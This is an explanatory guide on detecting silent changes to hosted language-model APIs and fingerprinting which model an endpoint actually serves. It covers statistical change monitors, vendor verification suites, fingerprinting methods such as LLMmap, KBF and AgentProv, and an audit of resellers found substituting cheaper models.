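Some APIs return a short code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer. OpenAI introduced it for tracking changes to its systems, according to the company's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). Microsoft's documentation describes it as representing the "backend configuration". One model can have several codes at once. A developer reported in *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that four requests to `gpt-3.5-turbo` returned one code three times and a different one once.

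A single unfamiliar code is therefore weak evidence of a change. The tester should store the code with every reference answer, then check whether codes absent before the alarm are common after it. If old and new codes appear during the same period, comparing answers by code may show which configuration behaves differently. An unchanged code doesn't rule out a change, because the provider decides what the code covers.

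Providers sometimes explain an alarm when asked. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm on the host Parasail, whose team told Leshin and colleagues that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. But when Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in June and July 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

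### Measure the size of the shift

A p-value depends on both the size of a change and the size of the sample. If an endpoint's rate of "heads" on the coin-toss prompt moves from 50% to 52%, a test with 40,000 answers from before the change and 40,000 from after gives a p-value of about 10<sup>−8</sup>. A move from 50% to 80% is 15 times as large, but with 50 answers on each side it gives a larger p-value, about 0.002. The tester should therefore report the shift itself with a confidence interval.

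Border inputs are unsuitable for judging how much a model has changed because they exaggerate small changes by design. An update that hardly affects ordinary answers can break every tie. Longer completions from ordinary prompts are a better guide, especially if the tester has measured how known changes affect the same prompts. For an open-weight model, these changes could include switching to 8-bit weights, another inference engine or a smaller model from the same family. A shift no larger than that from changing engines is probably not worth an expensive investigation, unless the user needs to reproduce exact answers.

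### Run the evaluation that matters to the user

Even a large shift can leave answer quality unchanged, so the last step is to test the API on the user's own task and compare the score with one from before the alarm.

An endpoint can be unstable and still do well on a quality test, as happened with Kimi K2. DeepInfra's endpoint was the one that raised an alarm at nearly every Stability Monitor check in November 2025. On November 15, Moonshot, the model's developer, tested the same version of the model at DeepInfra and other hosts. Its test, described in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, sends 4,000 requests and examines tool calls, the structured messages through which a model uses other software. All 1,365 of DeepInfra's tool calls had the required format.

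DeepInfra also passed the check on whether the model calls tools at the right moments. This check uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made with the share of the official API's calls that the host reproduced. Because sampling is random, repeated runs of the official API don't fully match each other. They averaged 84%, with a low of 82.7%, and Moonshot AI set the pass mark at 80%. Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%.

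Moonshot sells access to Kimi K2, so it competes with the hosts it grades. However, it has published the code and half of the test requests, so others can repeat much of the work. The test covers only tool calls, and DeepInfra's instability may have affected other tasks.

A low score doesn't show that a host has altered the weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the published weights of Kimi K2 on vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own API. To find the cause, the engineer applied the model's prompt template outside vLLM and sent the finished prompt to a lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM filled in the template. vLLM was leaving out the marker after which the model begins its reply.

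After the engineer and Moonshot fixed this and a second template fault, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 and the F1 score to 83.6%, about the same as the official API's agreement with itself. There were still 318 invalid calls. Some named tools that the request had not included, which Moonshot's API prevents by limiting the tokens the model can generate.

An outsider usually can't take a host's software apart like this, but can record different kinds of failure separately. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models at many providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found differences between providers for every model. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised limit. Brand and Denain counted all of these as wrong answers, which suits a comparison of services but gives little information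 about the model behind them.

The evaluation also needs enough questions. In the same study, gpt-oss-120b scored between 74% and 80% across different prompts and temperatures, a range that chance alone could explain.

An evaluation can also find faults that a change monitor would miss because they have been present since an endpoint's launch. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b on the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, running the set 32 times on each host. Azure's median score was 80%, or 24 problems, while six other hosts solved 28. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that a Microsoft engineer confirmed Azure scored lower because it was running an old version of vLLM, which ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used the medium level. After the fix, Azure also solved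 28.

Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong decoding settings, so the suite tests those settings first. It also includes mathematics problems with very long answers, because short benchmarks can miss damage from quantization. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is reasonable after an alarm but too slow for daily monitoring.

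MiniMax, another Chinese developer, publishes a similar check for its M2 model. In the version in the testing library EvalScope, a correct deployment should match the expected tool-call behaviour at least 98% of the time. The default set has only 102 cases, so a deployment with three mismatches would fail even if every case counted towards that rate.

### What the monitors found

Logprob tracking has produced the largest set of live results. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints every hour for over four months in 2025, though not every endpoint for the whole period. They flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints:

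| Provider | Changes flagged | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
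| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **All** | **37** | **189** | **0.86** | **42.8** |

Publishing a model's weights evidently doesn't keep hosted copies of it stable, since 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rates differ too. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had the three changes to closed models in about 11 endpoint-years, or 0.27 a year per endpoint. The other seven providers had 34 changes in about 32 endpoint-years, or 1.1 a year per endpoint.

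The table is a poor basis for ranking individual providers. If changes occur at random, finding none in Hyperbolic's 1.8 endpoint-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6 changes per endpoint per year, which is higher than the rate at Nebius. The limit for OpenAI is 0.43, so its record is better evidence of stability, at least for changes large enough for the alarm rule to detect.

In B3IT's shorter live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days in early 2026 and flagged eight, including the Mistral endpoint at Together AI. Two others, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, served DeepSeek-V3-0324. Together AI had redirected that model to V3.1 on 23 January. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made a similar swap, but they cite no confirmation from either host.

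Eight changes in 23 days equals 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate from logprob tracking. This doesn't mean that endpoints became less stable in 2026, because B3IT can detect much smaller changes than the live logprob rule, the trial covered only cheap endpoints, and eight alarms are compatible with any rate from about 1.0 to 4.7 per endpoint-year.

Stability Monitor's published live results are case studies, with no overall count. They contrast DeepInfra with Moonshot, whose own endpoint raised no alarms, and describe the hardware switch at Parasail. Current results appear on a public website, Stability Arena. Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* presents the site as an early map of the industry, not a report card. Project VAIL, where three of the Stability Monitor paper's four authors work, distinguishes an endpoint's stability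 from its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the developer's own version.

### Counting changes without ground truth

Logprob tracking and B3IT together raised 45 alarms, and a public record directly confirms one. The other 44 may still be correct, because most providers publish too little to confirm or refute an alarm, and those that Chauvin and colleagues asked gave no details. Nebius's remark about regular changes makes its seven alarms more believable as a group but doesn't confirm any of them.

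Some indirect evidence suggests many of the alarms were real. Two of the changes that logprob tracking flagged on free endpoints also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models. Random noise would rarely affect both, though a burst of traffic might if the endpoints share servers. This overlap also means that the 37 flagged changes may represent only 35 separate events.

The true number of changes could also be higher than the count, because the live rule does not flag small shifts or slow drift. Nobody knows how many changes it missed.

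Chauvin and colleagues conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive. Their data are good evidence that output distributions shift often, but weaker evidence that providers fail to disclose the changes, because the researchers describe no systematic comparison of the 37 alarms with changelogs. That comparison matters because a change may have been disclosed. In the Together AI case, the host had announced the switch.

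Changelogs could also help measure how many real changes a monitor catches. A researcher could monitor endpoints whose hosts publish dated redirects, then count how many redirects raised an alarm. Redirects usually replace the whole model, so a high detection rate would be only weak evidence that the monitor catches subtler changes such as quantization. Measuring false alarms this way is harder, because a host may change a model without listing the change in its changelog.

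A tester who publishes an alarm should describe it as a shift in the endpoint's output until the provider confirms the cause. The tester should also give the dates, the prompts and the size of the shift so that others can check it.

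## Identifying which model is answering

A change detector shows that an endpoint's answers have shifted, but not which model is producing them. Customers who buy access through a reseller often need to know which model they are getting. To identify it, testers usually compare a behavioural fingerprint, a summary of the endpoint's answers to a set of prompts, with the answers of known models.

A fingerprint needs nearly the opposite properties from a change detector. A change detector should react when a provider edits the system prompt or quantizes the weights. A fingerprint should stay much the same, or it will fail to recognise the model at a second host. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, express this as two requirements on a query *q*, where *d* measures the difference between two answers:

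$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d\big(v(q),v'(q)\big)\big]\ \text{large},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d\big(v_s(q),v_{s'}(q)\big)\big]\ \text{small}$$

Here *v* and *v*′ are different models, and *v<sub>s</sub>* is model *v* under settings *s*, such as a system prompt and a temperature. Border inputs meet the first requirement but fail the second, because an input that produces a tie at one host often doesn't at another.

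### Verifying a name, choosing from a list, or answering "none of these"

A tester who asks "Is this GPT-5?" is verifying a claimed identity. The tester needs reference answers from GPT-5 and a threshold for how much the endpoint's answers may differ from them. A tester with no claim to check can instead pick the closest match from a list of known models, which is called closed-set identification.

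A closed-set method always names a model on the list, even when the true one is missing. Open-set identification adds the answer "unknown". *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) does this with a second score based on how well the answers fit the best candidate and how far that candidate is ahead of the others. If the score is below a threshold, the method reports an unknown model. The threshold is set using models left off the list, and the final test uses further models that were not used to set it.

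*CAPTA* (2026) measures how well such a rule can work. With 20 models on the list and five left off, its method recognised unknown models as unknown 89.9% of the time and named known models correctly 94.7% of the time. The threshold was set to wrongly reject known models 5% of the time. Unknown models were easier to detect when the list was shorter.

### LLMmap and its eight queries

LLMmap was an early method for identifying which model from a list of candidates is answering. Pasquini and colleagues wrote some queries by hand, generated similar ones with ChatGPT, and searched the pool of about 50 for eight that worked well together. The pool included questions about who made the model, harmful requests, which models refuse in different words, and sentences that mix languages.

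Asking a model for its name is unreliable. OpenChat 3.5 claimed to be ChatGPT, and Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, probably because their training data included other models' output. A wrong answer can still help identify a model that gives it consistently.

The method turns each query and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learns to identify the model from these lists. The training data covered 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and prompt template for each model, and the test data used different combinations. The network picked the right one of 42 models 95.3% of the time with all eight queries, and about 90% with three. It did worst on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with fine-tuned copies. A second version, which can add a model to its list without retraining, recognised added models 81% of the time.

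### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models asked for a random number tend to give some numbers more often than others. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, uses such preferences to identify models. In the method's ten tasks, the model gives a random number from 1 to 100 or from 1 to 10, a random letter, word, colour, animal or city, a favourite number or colour, or the result of a coin toss. Each task comes in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 combinations, called probe cells.

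Bruckner sent each prompt 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times to expensive models, and asked for one-word answers. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered 47, and GPT-4o usually answered 42, 37 or 57. For the median combination of model and prompt, the most common answer made up 71% of responses. Fingerprinting 165 models took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44, or $0.21 per model.

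To compare two distributions of answers, *P* and *Q*, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It measures how far each distribution is from their average, *M*:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the CUSUM calculations, with logarithms to base 2. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. *D* alone would be infinite whenever one model gave an answer that the other never gave.

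Suppose one model always says 42, and another says 42 half the time and 37 the other half. The average distribution gives 42 a probability of 0.75 and 37 a probability of 0.25. The two models' Kullback–Leibler divergences from this average are 0.415 and 0.208, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is their mean, is 0.31.

To verify a claimed identity, the tester collects a reference from a trusted source, such as the developer's own API. They compute the divergence in each cell, average it over the cells, and accept the claim if the average is at or below a threshold, *τ*. Sampling error makes the average greater than zero even when both sets of answers come from the same model. In Bruckner's data, the median was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

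A higher *τ* rejects fewer genuine models but accepts more impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the value of *τ* where the two kinds of error are equally common. With all 40 cells it was 7.3%, and it rose as Bruckner used fewer:

| Probe cells | Queries, at 15 per cell | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
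| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The 7.3% false rejection rate comes from only 165 genuine comparisons, one per model, so about 12 models were wrongly rejected. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

The conditions were also favourable, because both halves of each genuine comparison came from the same collection run and the same mix of hosts. When Bruckner compared different hosts, as a tester checking a reseller has to, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of the 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of different models. Bruckner treats these pairs as anomalies worth investigating, but some may be honest hosts running different software.

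The fingerprints also carry information about a model's family. Assigning each model to the family of its nearest neighbour was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. But further training can erase the resemblance. For example, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a documented descendant of Llama, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

The fingerprint of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, unexpectedly matched that of the open-weight Qwen3 235B. The two were as close as repeat fingerprints of the same model typically are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. Comparing 165 models with one another gives 13,530 pairs, so some close matches between unrelated models are likely.

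Like B3IT, the method is unsuitable for models that always reason before answering.

### How often an accusation is right

If few endpoints serve a different model from the one advertised, most of the endpoints a test flags can be false positives, even with an error rate of only 7.3%. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 serve a different model. The test catches about 46 of the 50, but it also flags about 69 (7.3%) of the 950 endpoints that serve the advertised model. Only 40% of the roughly 115 flagged endpoints actually serve a different model.

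The same test is much more trustworthy in a market where substitution is common:

| Endpoints that are mislabelled | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 45% | 91% |

Repeating the test helps only if chance caused the error. If an honest host adds a system prompt that changes which number the model picks most often, the endpoint will probably fail the second test too. Using a different method is a better check than repeating the same one. If 5% of endpoints were mislabelled, and a second fingerprint had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about 89% of the endpoints that failed both tests would be mislabelled.

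### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF*, the method that uses obscure facts, aims to avoid errors caused by a host's settings. Most models agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one request to the next, so the useful questions are about moderately obscure facts.

Fang and colleagues tested this with four models. On questions at the edge of its knowledge, each model repeated its stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other three gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time. On common facts, the other models matched 78% to 96% of the stored answers, which is too many to tell the models apart well. On very obscure facts, the models repeated their own stored answers less than half the time.

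The tester builds the question set by asking the official model for obscure numerical facts in 15 subjects, from chemistry to cryptography. For example, GPT-5.4's stored answer for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane is 126 °C. The tester repeats each question under different settings and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. They can also discard questions that a cheap model answers the same way.

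The tester then asks the official model the remaining questions again to see how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on three of its 224 questions, or 1.3%. Because three is a small count, the test uses a higher rate of about 4.4%, the upper end of a 99% confidence bound. An endpoint fails if it gives more mismatches than that rate would plausibly produce. With 224 questions and a 5% significance level, an endpoint fails at 16 mismatches, or 7%.

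Among 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a model from the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of correctly labelled endpoints, or in 28 later checks with new questions. But 44 checks without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 6.6%. At that rate, if 5% of endpoints were mislabelled, fewer than half of the flagged endpoints would actually be mislabelled.

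Fang and colleagues also compared methods on five models under six sets of conditions that differed in role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. ZeroPrint, one of the rival methods, measures how a model's answers change when the prompt changes slightly.

| Method | False alarms in 30 honest checks | Substitutions caught out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| *KBF* | 0 | 60 |
| Random numbers and strings (Zhang, Zhang and Qin) | 6 | 48 |
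| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| MMD test | 29 | 60 |

An exact test such as MMD should react to a new prompt or temperature, so its 29 alarms are mistakes only if the goal is to identify the model rather than detect any change. LLMmap's 19 false alarms are more surprising because its designers trained it on varied settings.

After the one-time cost of building the question set, an audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra.

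### Adapting the questions to the service

A fixed set of questions can fail on an application built for one purpose. For example, a medical assistant may refuse to complete computer code, and the tester then learns more about the assistant's instructions than about its model. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) uses another language model to write questions that suit the application, then compares the application's answers with those of each candidate model.

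The method then uses the service's own answers as prompts. Each candidate model continues part of an answer, and the method compares the result with what the service wrote next. The service and the candidates also respond to a follow-up question about the answer. Including a long passage of the service's text in the prompt reduces the effect of the service's hidden instructions. The method scores similarity in meaning and wording and picks the candidate with the highest total.

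The method identified the correct model from 27 candidates in 80.6% of 216 trials, which covered 12 models under 18 system prompts. ZeroPrint was correct in 48.1% and LLMmap in 36.6%. These figures are for three starting questions. With only one, the method's accuracy was between 56% and 66%.

Much of the gap arose because the older methods were given references collected with only one general system prompt. When Li and colleagues gave these methods references from many system prompts and cut the list to 12 candidates, ZeroPrint rose to 78.2%, while their own method reached 87.0%. Testers using an older method can therefore gain a lot by collecting references under varied conditions.

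The method returns the best match only if its score is far enough ahead of the runner-up's. Otherwise, it returns "none of the candidates".

### Which tool a model picks

Many models now work as agents, which call software tools to search, send email or book meetings. Some services return the tool call but no text. *AgentProv* identifies models by their choices between equivalent tools. For example, the tester offers a model several email tools, asks it to send a message and records which tool it picks. The tester does this 50 times in each of 20 situations, shuffling the tools so that their order doesn't matter.

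The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs among nine OpenAI models.

More importantly, hidden system prompts change a model's wording but often not its choice of tool. The researchers gave five small models three different system prompts without changing the weights. In 15 trials, the tool test raised one false alarm (7%), the MMD test raised ten (67%), and the rank test, which needs a local copy of the model, raised eight (53%). Fifteen trials are too few to be confident that the tool test's false alarm rate is 7%, but its advantage over the text tests is large. The tool test's one false alarm occurred when a customer-service prompt changed the format of Gemma 3 1B's tool calls.

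Hidden prompts seem to be common. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% reported prompt token counts that didn't match the model's official template. Work from 2026 also shows that a provider can imitate another model's fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint does not prove which model is answering.

### A perfect result that did not hold up

Token counts may be an even cheaper way to identify a model. Many APIs report how many tokens each prompt contained, and models that share a tokenizer should give the same counts, apart from a constant difference due to their templates. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether these counts could show that two models belong to the same family.

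Chen sent 30 texts to both models in each pair and, for each text, subtracted one model's count from the other's. The score was the share of texts with the most common difference, so a score of 1 means that the difference was the same for every text. Among 12 development pairs, each of the six same-family pairs averaged at least 0.79, and each of the six unrelated pairs averaged at most 0.53. Chen fixed the threshold at 0.725 before testing 12 new pairs.

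Only six of the new pairs produced enough data. Rate limits, account restrictions or responses without token counts ruled out the others. Among those six, the method recognised two of the four same-family pairs, a sensitivity of 50% (95% confidence interval 15% to 85%), and correctly separated both unrelated pairs.

In one failure, dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.43, although the undated versions had scored 0.79 in development. The data don't show why, but the tokenizer, the template or the provider's way of counting could have differed.

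Chen concludes that matching counts are evidence of shared text-processing software, but different counts do not rule out a shared family. With other fingerprints too, a threshold can look perfect on the models used to choose it, so its error rates should be measured on models the researchers have not used before. Failed requests should also be reported separately. In this study, counting them as mismatches would have made the method look worse at recognising families, and omitting them without comment would have hidden that it worked on only half the pairs.

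### An audit of resellers

Some resellers offer closed models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't sell access, and don't document where they send each request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. They searched the code that accompanies research papers and found 17 such services in the code for 187 papers, 116 of them published at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. If a service substitutes another model, a paper that used it may attribute its results to the wrong model.

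Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited eight models at each of three services, making 24 endpoints. LLMmap named the wrong model for 11 of them (45.83%). It named the right model for another three (12.5%), but their answers were much further from the reference than the official API's.

Some mismatches suggest that a service substituted a cheaper model. At one service, the model labeled GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and did far worse than the official GPT-4o-mini on a mathematics competition. At two services, the model labeled as DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. In other cases the apparent substitute was newer. For example, a model labeled Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash.

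The strength of the 11 failures as evidence depends on LLMmap's false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues measured it on six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substitute, and found 3% false alarms and 5% misses. At those rates, false alarms alone could not explain 11 failures. But when Fang and colleagues tested LLMmap, it raised false alarms for five of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight failures on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten. The true rate in this audit was probably lower, since LLMmap correctly named all eight models on the official APIs.

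LLMmap detects a mismatch more reliably than it names the model being served. It identified GPT-5 at two services as GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion weights. Yet accuracy on the mathematics competition fell by 2 to 8 percentage points, far less than such a swap should cause. The answers were also far from the GLM reference. The true model may not have been on the list, or the services may have altered GPT-5's settings, and LLMmap returned the nearest name available.

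A model can also pass the fingerprint check and still give much worse answers than it does on the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced or turned off its reasoning to save money.

The researchers found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. Fang and colleagues found signs of a relationship with price among seven platforms that sell Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed their test on five platforms, and the more expensive version failed on one. In their wider audit of resellers, seven of 28 endpoints failed, though two of those seven were close to the threshold. Six of the seven sold Claude models.

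Resellers can change suppliers at any time, and four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. They recommend that anyone who has to use a reseller check the fingerprint before starting, then repeat a few of the queries every day or every few thousand requests.
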